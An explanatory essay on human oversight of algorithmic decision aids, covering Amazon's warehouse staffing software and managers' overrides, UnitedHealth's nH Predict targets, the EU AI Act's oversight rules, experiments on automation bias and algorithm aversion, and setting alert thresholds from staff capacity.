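The main system, Full Facility Load Balancing, forecasts package volumes and works out how many people each task needs. It recommends moving workers from overstaffed tasks to understaffed ones. It recalculates about every three minutes, according to AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026), a summary of the June article. The pilot focuses on loading packages into outbound carts, which Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) describes as Amazon's biggest target for automating labour decisions.

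Amazon is also testing a system called Right Station Link, in which wearable devices record when support staff check in. These support roles account for about $2.8 billion of labour spending, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) tests system for warehouse staff to track check-ins*.

One of the first warehouses Amazon built for its robots had 3,500 workers and 110 salaried managers, or about 32 workers per manager, according to BloombergQuint. No manager could work out every few minutes where each worker would be most useful, so a company would understandably want software to help.

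Amazon's planners projected that load balancing could save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. Amazon disputes these figures and says they came from hypothetical models. The projected saving is about $28 per hour of labour, so it seems to come almost entirely from paying for fewer hours. A manager who keeps two spare people on a task gives up part of that saving, even if the task runs perfectly.

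### What managers did and why

The fullest account of the July report is *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Some managers ignored the recommendations. Others asked engineers to switch off the automatic controls, or wanted warehouse heads to have the power to do so. Amazon's documents also mention managers who overstaffed, exploited loopholes in the rules and edited time records to hide hours, actions that are workarounds as well as overrides.

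Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager asked for it to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to suspend it.

The managers' reasons were practical obstacles, missing information and a preference for more staff. The table groups them and lists a suggested remedy for each.

| Reason | Type of problem | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
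| Workers could not take new tasks while systems synchronised | Obstacle | Let managers assign them by hand in the meantime |
| The controls stopped managers from reassigning idle workers | Obstacle | Give managers that authority |
| The software cut staff after a brief dip in volume | Missing or misused information | Allow for the length of the dip and the time a move takes |
| It took workers away from urgent areas | Missing information | Let managers mark work as urgent |
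| It did not allow for differences in ability | Missing information | Use measured performance on each task |
| Managers wanted to keep more people in their own area | Preference, or doubt about the forecast | Test whether the extra people are needed |

The complaint about brief dips is plausible because moving people takes time. Suppose packages stop arriving at a station, leaving two workers idle. The software detects this after three minutes, and the workers take another four to reach a different task. If packages return nine minutes after they stopped, each worker has done two minutes of useful work elsewhere and then spends four minutes walking back while packages pile up. On these assumptions, moving them gets more done than leaving them in place only if the lull lasts more than 11 minutes. Frequent recalculation does no harm if the software accounts for this, but a manager who can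 see the next truck at the door may predict the length of a lull more accurately than the software.

One manager asked whether the algorithm took into account that Henry, who is 6 foot 3 and weighs 250 pounds, was far better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67, under five feet tall and weighs less than 100 pounds. If the software treats all workers as interchangeable, it will sometimes recommend a poor swap. But some of what managers believe about workers is better left out of the software. Henry's size and Henrietta's age are crude substitutes for a record of how well each does the task, and an employer that assigned work by age could face a discrimination claim.

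Wanting spare staff is harder to classify. A manager answers for her own area, so she has a private interest, much like the independent car-parts stores, in having two extra people who keep her from falling behind while the whole warehouse pays for them. But spare workers also insure the warehouse against missed trucks. At $28 an hour, two of them cost $560 for a ten-hour shift. If a missed truck costs $5,000, they are worth keeping if they prevent one on more than about one shift in nine. Amazon could check whether they do from its records, unless managers have hidden the hours.

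An earlier Amazon program, AutoFlow, had a simpler problem when it at first assigned half a worker to a station. Division can produce this result, for example when 40 packages an hour reach a station and one person can handle 80. But a manager has to send one worker, send nobody, or have someone split their time with a nearby station. Managers could not have followed the instruction as written, even if they trusted the software or faced a penalty for overriding it.

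### Amazon's plan and its reply

Amazon's planners wrote in one document, according to IT之家, that good recommendations were necessary but not sufficient, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model. In another, they argued that Amazon could not really measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. They planned to track manual changes more closely and then restrict how far managers could deviate from its recommendations. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes them as writing, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." Their measures of success for that year included fewer manual interventions in staffing.

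Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of its story was wrong. The company said it was testing the technology at a small number of US sites, where managers still made the final staffing decisions and the software only gave them better information. It said the quotations came from an early planning document, and that the Slack channel, set up to collect feedback on the pilot, included only a handful of managers. Amazon said the problems those managers described were neither widespread nor continuing, and that it would refine the software before any wider launch.

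Part of this reply is persuasive. People use a feedback channel mostly to report problems, so it can't show how common those problems are. The same was true of the comments typed into hospital alerts. Managers could make final decisions during the pilot, but that doesn't rule out a plan to restrict this power later, so the reply is less reassuring about the plan.

BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* attributes the overrides mainly to distrust, but several of the complaints describe specific faults that could have caused that distrust. The published accounts contain no figures on late packages, costs or injuries with and without the overrides, so nobody outside Amazon can yet tell whether the managers or the software made better decisions.

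### What enforcement would reveal

Amazon's argument about accuracy is partly right. If the software recommends ten people for a task and the manager keeps twelve, the company cannot tell whether ten would have been enough, even if every package leaves on time. It can find out only if managers try ten. Researchers in the Swiss job-centre trial had a similar problem, learning little about the quality of the advice because caseworkers so rarely followed it. Enforcement could also expose managers who have been keeping staff they did not need.

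But Amazon can check much of the software's work even when managers ignore its advice. If the software forecasts 600 packages in the next hour and 580 arrive, the forecast was good no matter who was on shift (although staffing further up the line can affect how many arrive). Amazon can also measure how quickly people load packages at whatever staffing levels managers choose. It needs someone to follow the advice only to measure the effect of the recommended staffing level.

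Even then, Amazon does not have to enforce the software's recommendations everywhere at once. It could enforce them on randomly chosen shifts and let managers decide on the others, much as the American car-parts retailer carried out its buyers' overrides in only some stores. It could then compare labour hours, late packages and injuries between the two sets of shifts. If it enforced the recommendations everywhere, it would not know how its warehouses would have performed under their managers.

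Managers would still need a way to stop the software in an emergency. Analysts should count the shifts on which managers do this as enforced, because the software may have done worst on them, and leaving them out would make it look better than it was.

### What enforcement would conceal

One manager complained that automatic staffing changes kept packages circulating through the building when they should have been processed the first time. If the controls simply prevent a manager like her from overriding the software, Amazon loses the record of where she would have done so. A similar record allowed Alibaba to change its packing algorithm to fit the work.

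Amazon would also learn little from its measure of success. If managers cannot intervene, the number of interventions falls to zero whether the recommendations are good or bad, as it does with hospital alerts that block an order. Amazon could keep some of the information that interventions provide by letting managers record an objection and a reason even when they have to comply.

Strict controls could also lead to more falsified records. Suppose each worker can load 50 packages an hour, and a manager uses twelve people to load 600 but hides two of them from the time records. Software that learns from those records will calculate that ten people loaded 60 packages each. The next time it expects 600 packages, it will recommend ten people, who can load only 500. The manager then has more reason to hide two workers, and the records will falsely show high adherence and an accurate model.

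Managers who edit time records would not be the only people in these warehouses to get round a measurement system. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of ethnographic research in Amazon's fulfilment centres to describe how workers respond to managers' interventions and productivity demands. Better tracking, such as Right Station Link, might make hours harder to hide, but it would not correct a recommendation that provided too few people.

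### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

An employer can also enforce an algorithm's advice by setting staff a target, without blocking anything. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, had done this with an algorithm called nH Predict. The algorithm uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. STAT reported that managers at UnitedHealth's subsidiary NaviHealth told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction and later tightened the target to 1%. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

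One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average, a care coordinator with 30 such patients would have six days to spare in total. Two patients who each needed three more days because of an infection would use up that allowance. She could give a third patient more time only if another went home early. The software would let her request a longer stay, but she might lose her job if she did so too often.

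This kind of pressure also undermines the argument that compliance lets a company measure accuracy. If staff make each stay match the prediction, the predictions will appear almost perfect. The records would show that patients left on day 20, as predicted, but not whether they were well enough to leave. To find that out, the insurer would have to look at falls, hospital readmissions and how patients managed at home. Similarly, if a warehouse manager assigns ten people because the software recommended ten, that does not confirm that ten was the right number.

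UnitedHealth denied that it used the algorithm to make coverage decisions. It said the tool was a guide that helped staff tell families and care providers what help a patient might need, and that the company based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

Families who sued the company that month alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. That suggests many of those denials were wrong, but the figure can't be used as the algorithm's error rate. By the families' own estimate, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the families' claims but let their breach of contract claims continue.

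The stakes are different at Amazon, where the immediate effect of a bad recommendation is usually a late parcel or an exhausted worker. But in both cases, it is unclear how much authority a person has over the final decision if her employer penalises her for using it.

### Responsibility without authority

Amazon says its managers remain responsible for staffing decisions. If it also enforces the software's recommendations, a manager could be responsible for decisions she was not allowed to make. If the software moves two of her workers and she then misses a truck, her superiors may ask why she did not prevent it. Keeping the workers adds to the count of manual interventions that Amazon wants to reduce, even if nothing goes wrong. She can be blamed either way, while the people who designed the software and set its limits are less visible.

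Madeleine Elish, one of the researchers who studied Duke's sepsis nurses, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers.

A manager who follows the software still shares responsibility for the outcome if she knew the recommendation was wrong, could have overridden it and did nothing. But when a hard limit prevented her from acting, whoever set the limit should answer for the result. An organisation can tell these cases apart by recording what the software recommended, what the manager wanted to do and whether the controls stopped her. It should also judge her performance against the staff she was allowed to have, because otherwise she has a good reason to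 hide workers from the time records.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

European law partly protects the power to override. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and decide in any particular situation not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

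The rule would not cover Amazon's pilot or UnitedHealth's algorithm as reported, because both were used in the United States. It might not cover the staffing software even in Europe. The act's list of high-risk uses includes allocating tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating their performance. Software that only counts how many people each task needs may fall outside the first category. If Amazon responded to the complaint about Henry and Henrietta by taking individual ability into account, the software would be more likely to qualify as high-risk. A system that tracked individual workers closely enough to evaluate them could also qualify.

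These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that EU legislators agreed in 2026 postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in the workplace.

Even where Article 14 applies, it does not require companies to let every shift manager override the software. A company could give that power to a small central team, which might comply with the law but would do little for a manager with idle workers and a truck about to leave. The article also does not specify how often people may use the power before their employer counts it against them. A target like the one reported at NaviHealth would leave the override button in place, so a regulator would have to argue that staff who risk dismissal for pressing it lack the authority Article 26 requires.

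## Experiments on when people follow automated advice

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices show this bias, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Designers can instead change how often the system raises false alarms, when its advice arrives, what explanation comes with it and how far a person may alter it. Researchers have tested these choices in experiments, mostly with students and paid online participants.

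Nearly all the volunteers could carry out any recommendation by pressing a key or typing a number. Their behaviour shows whether people are willing to follow advice they can act on. That is useful for reducing disuse and automation bias, but it reveals little about a nurse who agrees with an alert and cannot prescribe the drug.

### False alarms and missed events

A warning system can give a false alarm or miss a real problem. Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, argued that these errors should affect people differently. He used *compliance* for acting on an alert and *reliance* for carrying on as normal while the system is silent. Compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct.

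The two values can differ widely. In the earlier example of a hospital that screens 1,000 patients, only 14% of the 114 alerts were correct, but the absence of an alert was correct for 882 of the other 886 patients, or 99.5%. A nurse there should check an alert before acting on it, but has little reason to re-examine patients without one.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested Meyer's idea on 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The student had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials.

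One group had no help, and the other three heard a spoken alert when an automated aid detected a failure. The first aid was perfect. The second caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The third gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right 60% of the time, and the researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
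|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average time after a correct alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Students agreed with correct alerts | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Students agreed with false alerts | – | – | 35% | – |
| Students agreed with correct silences | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Students agreed with wrong silences | – | – | – | 5% |

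Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alerts as fast as those with the perfect aid, because an alert always meant a real failure. But the aid could stay silent during a failure, so they kept watching the gauge and did worse with the joystick. Both results fit Meyer's account.

Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a correct alert as those with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also did worse with the joystick while the aid was silent, even though its silence always meant that the gauge was fine. On both tasks, they did worse than students with no aid. The false alarms had apparently made them trust both the alerts and the silences less. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and may come to regard the whole system as unreliable.

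Reducing false alarms therefore saves people time and attention, but it usually means more missed cases. The aid that never gave a false alarm warned of only eight of 40 failures. The students could still see the gauge for themselves, but hospital staff have no gauge that shows who has sepsis. A hospital may reasonably accept many false alarms to prevent one death.

The experiment was also small, with about eight students in each group, and its alerts were more accurate than many real ones. Even with the aid that gave false alarms, 56% of alerts were correct, compared with 12% for the original Epic sepsis model at Michigan.

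A larger body of evidence suggests that people adjust to the quality of alerts. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined 22 studies in which volunteers did two tasks at once. When the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that were correct) was 10 percentage points higher, the share of alerts people followed without checking was about 7 points higher. The share they checked was about 5 points lower, though this second figure comes from only three studies.

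Telling people how reliable the alerts are may help them adjust sooner. In Schuler's own experiments, participants who were told this changed their behaviour slightly faster than those who had to learn it from experience. The wording can also matter a great deal. Schuler describes a study that asked 48 doctors how likely a patient with a positive test result was to be ill. The doctors were right in 10% of cases when they received the information as probabilities and in 46% when they received it as counts of people.

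A hospital could therefore add a line to its alert such as "16 of the last 114 patients with this alert were ill". The line would be easy to display, but each ward would need its own figure because the alert's predictive value depends on how common the condition is there.

### How reliable an aid has to be

The US Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know whether its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to radar controllers. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) drew on 12 experiments that compared people with and without an imperfect aid. They estimated that an aid starts to improve performance when it is right about 65% of the time. Wickens and Dixon had earlier reached a similar figure by another method. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so an aid that is right 60% of the time could help or harm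 performance.

A hospital can't use 65% accuracy as the pass mark for its alerts, because overall accuracy includes all the patients for whom the software correctly raised no alert. The software in the screening example is right about 898 patients in 1,000, or 90%, although six in seven of its alerts are false. Software that never raised an alert would be right about 98% of the patients but would miss every patient who needed one.

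Rein and colleagues had the same trouble with the aircraft software. Its accuracy was above the confidence interval when they counted a large set of harmless encounters it had correctly ignored, and below the interval when they counted none. They also looked for a minimum positive predictive value, which is closer to what a controller experiences, but the 12 experiments showed no reliable link between that value and performance.

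*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which people performed poorly even with a very accurate aid. The aid gave them a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. It was sensitive enough to be right about 93% of the time if it made both kinds of error equally often. People combined its judgements with their own less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. Participants were free to follow the aid, so this was disuse.

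### Letting people adjust a forecast

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Researchers call this *algorithm aversion*. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether giving people a little control over the algorithm would reduce it.

In the first experiment, 288 participants predicted how 20 American high school students had ranked in a maths test, based on nine facts about each student. Accurate predictions could earn them up to $5. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, only 32% chose the model. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could change 10 of the 20 predictions by any amount. Participants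 in these two groups made smaller errors because more of them used the model.

A second experiment, with 816 online participants, reduced how much people could change the model's predictions. When participants could not change them at all, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% when they could change them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% when the limit was 2. A change of 2 percentiles can barely reduce errors that average 17.5, so people seemed to want some say in the result even if they could not correct the model's mistakes. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the predictions were more satisfied and more likely to choose the model again.

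Adjustment gives staff some authority over the result, but the kind of limit matters if they know something the software does not. Suppose a warehouse manager may change a recommended crew of ten by only one person, but knows that an unscheduled truck will require fourteen. The limit blocks the correction she has the best reason to make. Being allowed a few large changes each week would suit her better, and in the first experiment this kind of control attracted almost as many people as a limit on the size of each change.

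Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a different task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. Among their 280 participants, 51% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, and 74% chose it when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. The average error was 128 bicycles in the group that could not adjust the model's predictions, 110 in the group that could adjust them by up to 50, and 100 in a group that saw every prediction and could change it freely.

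The model's average error was about 80, so even the people who could change its predictions freely would on average have done better to leave them alone. But 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions.

Adjustment can also give people confidence that they have not earned. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave the school prediction task to 292 people, mostly university students in Zurich. Participants chose between predictions from an algorithm and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Two-thirds chose the algorithm when they had to accept the prediction as it stood, and the share was 7 percentage points higher when they could adjust it. (The all-or-nothing figure is much higher than Dietvorst and colleagues' 32%, but their participants were choosing between the model and their own judgement.)

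Participants who could adjust the predictions rated their confidence at 48 out of 100, against 41 for those who could not. But their changes made the predictions less accurate. They were least likely to intervene when the prediction was furthest from the truth, and the changes they made in those cases tended to be smaller. They also stayed closer to the algorithm's predictions than to almost identical predictions from another person. This difference is a direct measure of automation bias.

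The participants may have had no way of recognising the algorithm's worst errors. If a student's background suggests a low score but she scores very high, the algorithm will be badly wrong, and a person who reads the same nine facts probably will be too. The call screeners in Allegheny County were better placed to correct a score because they had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records. Human review is more likely to improve accuracy when the reviewer has information the software lacks.

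### Vending machines in Tokyo

Evidence from working staff is less encouraging than the laboratory results. For *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi ran a field experiment at a company that operates drinks machines in the Tokyo area. Each week, his algorithm chose the products for each machine and updated its estimates from the sales. In simulations, it increased revenue.

In the field, workers on average did not follow the advice, so revenue did not rise. They had financial incentives to increase sales, but the main reason they gave for not following the advice was the extra work, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022). For example, if replacing one product takes ten minutes and the algorithm recommends two changes on each of 30 machines, a worker needs ten more hours that week. Letting her adjust the sales forecast would not give her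 that time.

Kawaguchi also asked workers to predict how new products would sell, and built their predictions into the algorithm's starting estimates. Some workers then followed its advice. The best performers had been more likely than others to ignore the advice, but were more likely to follow it once it included their views. HKUST (2023) describes the overall improvement as slight.

As at Alibaba, some of this improvement may have come from advice that moved closer to what workers already planned to do. The experiment also does not directly test Dietvorst and colleagues' method, because contributing a forecast is a different kind of control from adjusting the final answer. It does show that staff with good reason to want higher sales can still turn down advice that creates more work.

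### When and how advice arrives

Designers can reduce some of the work of using advice by changing how they deliver it. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 70 trials of systems that advised clinicians. Four features were associated with success: the advice appeared automatically as part of the clinician's normal work, arrived at the time and place of the decision, recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient, and came from a computer. Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 (94%) significantly improved clinical practice, compared with 68% across all the trials.

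Each of the first three features saves effort. Advice to "halve the dose" spares a doctor from having to work out what to do about a patient's declining kidney function. Automatic advice also reaches people who would not ask for it. People not asking was a problem with the first version of Penda's software in Kenya.

The review does not prove that these features caused the success. Most trials compared using a system with using none, so a hospital whose software had all four features may also have trained its staff better or picked an easier problem. A statistically significant improvement can also be small.

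Hospitals have also changed since 2005. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) reports that by 2017 more than 90% of acute hospitals in the United States had electronic records. An automatic message in 2005 competed with fewer others for a doctor's attention than one that appears among dozens today.

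Their review of 75 studies finds strong evidence that computerised prescribing with decision support can reduce medication errors, but the benefit varies with the design of the alerts and the setting. One of the studies found that the software did not match clinicians' workflow at 14 of 18 American sites. In another, kidney alerts that took account of the patient's circumstances led to fewer inappropriate overrides than standard alerts did. Automatic delivery still seems useful, provided the system delivers little that is irrelevant. (Hospitals that redesigned their drug alerts came to much the same view.)

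A recommended action may require something that staff do not have, such as housing in Los Angeles. Designers who replace an assessment with a recommendation therefore have to check that staff can carry it out.

### Explanations and what to do with them

In their bicycle experiment, Bohlen and colleagues found no clear evidence that people use a model more sensibly when they can see how it works, as designers often hope they will. About half the participants saw graphs of how the temperature, the hour and other factors affected the predictions. Of those who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% chose it after seeing the graphs and 60% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors were also slightly smaller among participants who saw the graphs, but the researchers estimated that they would need almost 1,300 participants to confirm an effect that small.

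Participants saw these graphs, which described the model in general, once before they started. Explaining each prediction might have helped more. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* that, across many experiments, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people performed with it.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2026 reanalysis of the 74 papers in that review, offers a possible reason. People and AI together tended to beat either alone when participants received explanations and also learned whether their decisions had been right. With explanations but no such feedback, the combination tended to fall short. Feedback may help people learn which explanations accompany good advice. The finding is tentative because it compares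 studies that also differed in other ways, and few of the original experiments gave participants feedback.

Explanations can give staff information they lack about when to trust the advice, but staff need time to read them. Feedback can be harder to provide, particularly about families that a child-protection agency never visited.

People may understand clearly why software recommended something and still not know what to do. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers as they worked through a realistic case with a mock-up of an AI system. The doctors had to choose drug doses for a patient whom other doctors were also treating, and the teachers had to place students in courses.

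From the interviews, the researchers identified 12 kinds of information that people wanted and 60 actions they would take with it. Some actions would be in the software, such as opening a patient's record or messaging another doctor. Others would be outside it, such as phoning the pharmacist or talking to a student's parent. A third group were changes of mind. One doctor could say only "I would trust the application more" when asked what they would do after learning which variables the model had used.

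Mansi and colleagues suggest that designers use this list to state what they expect a user to do with each piece of information, then check whether users do it. For example, a note that the software has not considered a patient's other medicines could prompt a doctor to call the pharmacist, if one is on duty. A chart showing that age added 12 points to a patient's risk gives the doctor no such step to take, like the risk factors that nobody could act on in the English falls programme. The interviews record what people said they would do with a mock-up, so they cannot show that better explanations improve decisions.

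### Making people decide first

An organisation can also ask people to record their own judgement before they see the advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in two experiments where participants judged defendants accused of various crimes. Participants received support from a supposed AI system before or after making their own judgement. Incorrect support made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they received it before judging.

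Deciding before seeing the advice gives a person something to compare it with, so she is less likely to accept a mistake just because she hasn't thought about the case. It also takes time, and one extra minute per visit would add an hour and a quarter to the day of a doctor in Pinggu who sees 75 patients. People who have committed to a wrong answer may also be slower to accept a correct one, so deciding first could increase disuse while reducing automation bias.

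Evidence from health care gives some reason not to separate the two steps everywhere. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. That comparison does not directly test the effect of deciding first. A hospital could reserve the extra step for serious decisions that are hard to reverse, where an unnoticed mistake would do the most harm.

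### Following good advice and bad advice

Features that persuade people to follow correct advice can also persuade them to follow incorrect advice. If software makes 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones, a redesign that makes staff more willing to accept them can lead staff to follow more of the wrong ones as well as more of the right ones.

| | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
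| Right recommendations followed | 48 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Adherence | 54% | 86% |

Staff now follow 24 more right recommendations and eight more wrong ones. The redesign is worthwhile if following a wrong recommendation does less than three times as much harm as following a right one does good. That may be the case for ordering yoghurt but not for prescribing a powerful drug. The adherence rate alone can't show whether the redesign is worthwhile. Because only 80 of the 100 recommendations are right, staff who follow more than 80% of them must be following some wrong ones.

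Organisations should therefore measure how often staff follow correct advice separately from how often they follow wrong advice, as Dixon and colleagues did. Students using the aid that gave false alarms agreed with 93% of its correct alerts but only 35% of its false ones. A good design widens that gap. Feedback and better information may do so, whereas pressure to comply is likely to raise both figures.

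Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. They expressed differences in standard deviations so that they could compare unlike tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

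The result depended on whether the person or the automated system was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks.

| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people gained 14 percentage points from the AI's help but still did worse than the AI alone. With the birds, people and the AI together did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. If so, a feature that encourages people to follow advice will tend to help with tasks like the hotel reviews and may do harm with tasks like the birds, where people's own judgement improves the result.

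AI has improved a great deal since mid-2023, so it would now come out ahead in more of these comparisons. Human review might then reduce accuracy in more tasks, unless the reviewers have information that the AI lacks. But an organisation that needs a person to make the decision, for legal or practical reasons, cannot use the AI alone. The relevant comparison for that organisation is between people with and without AI, and the average effect of adding AI was clearly positive.

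Dividing the work in advance, so that the AI handles only the parts it does better, might avoid some of the losses. Only three of the 106 experiments tested this. Their average result was positive, but they were too few to rule out chance.

### Willing staff without the means to act

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in results between types of participant, which is some reassurance that findings from volunteers also apply to professionals. But their review cannot show whether the findings hold in professionals' workplaces. A volunteer's task ends once they accept a diagnosis, but a doctor may still need a scanner, a bed and a colleague's signature to act on it.

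At best, the designs in these experiments would have improved the choice of who got the next vacant flat, but none would have given the Los Angeles caseworker a flat to offer.

Liu and colleagues point out that organisations often use predictions to share out scarce resources when adding resources might do more for their goals. They mention two education programmes that suggest how much this can matter. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out found weak effects or none. The two settings differ in many ways, and the Wisconsin study is weaker evidence because it was not a trial. But the Georgia programme included advising, whereas a school warned about a pupil must still find someone with time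 to help.

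## Matching the amount of advice to what staff can handle

An organisation that cannot give its staff more time or places can still control how much advice it sends them, mainly by changing the score that triggers an alert. If it sets that score without working out how many alerts staff can handle, they may find fewer ill patients than they would with a stricter setting.

### Setting a threshold from capacity

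Suppose a hospital has 200 patients, eight of them ill with a condition that staff might miss. A nurse has three hours a day to review alerts and each review takes 15 minutes, so she can review 12 a day. A low alert threshold would flag 40 patients, seven of them ill, while a high one would flag 15, five of them ill.

The nurse can review only 12 of the 40 patients flagged at the low threshold. If she takes them in arbitrary order, such as by bed number, she will find an average of 12 × 7/40 = 2.1 ill patients. At the high threshold, she will find an average of 12 × 5/15 = 4, even though that threshold misses three ill patients instead of one.

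A ranked list removes most of this difference. Both thresholds use the same score, so if the software lists patients from the highest score down, the first 12 names are the same whether the list has 15 names or 40. The table assumes that the score does not separate ill from well patients within the top 15 or within the next 25. If it does, a ranked list will do better than the figures in the table.

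| Ill patients found, on average | Low threshold (40 flagged) | High threshold (15 flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 reviews, arbitrary order | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 12 reviews, ranked list | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 18 reviews, ranked list | 5.2 | 5.0 |

With the longer list, the nurse would find about 1.2 more ill patients in six more reviews. The first three reviews would cover the rest of the top 15, and the nurse would find one ill patient in 45 minutes. The other three would go to the 25 lower-scoring patients, only two of whom are ill, so the nurse would need about three hours to find each one.

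Ranking works less well when patients arrive throughout the day, because the nurse may have used up her 12 reviews before the patient with the highest score comes in. The number of alerts also varies from day to day. If alerts occur independently, a threshold that produces an average of 12 a day will produce more than 12 on about 42% of days. A threshold that averages nine will exceed her capacity on about 12% of days, and on quiet days she can work further down the list.

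Raising the alert threshold does not help the ill patients who fall below it, and it can hide a shortage of staff. A nurse who receives 12 alerts and reviews them all appears to be keeping up. To find out whether it needs another nurse, the hospital should also count the patients above the lower threshold whom nobody reviewed, and check later how many were ill.

### Net benefit when resources run out

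The choice of threshold also depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed case. *Net benefit* puts both on one scale. *Preparing for the bedside*, a study of a model that predicts postpartum depression, gives the formula:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the probability of illness above which a clinician would act. A clinician who would review a patient with a 5% chance of illness accepts 19 unnecessary reviews for each useful one, so a false positive counts 1/19 as much as a true positive.

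The next table applies this to the hospital, with the results multiplied by 200 to give a total for all the patients.

| Net benefit for 200 patients | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse reviews everyone flagged | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Nurse reviews 12, in arbitrary order | 1.6 | 3.6 |

The low threshold is better when staff have unlimited time, but when they can complete only 12 reviews and do them in arbitrary order, the high threshold is more than twice as good for the same patients and model.

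*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of prediction models for heart surgery, points out that a model has clinical value only if it improves on the alternatives, including treating everyone or nobody. The net benefit is zero for reviewing nobody and would be −2.1 for reviewing all 200 patients. Most studies of these surgical models do not report net benefit, so they don't show whether using the models would improve decisions.

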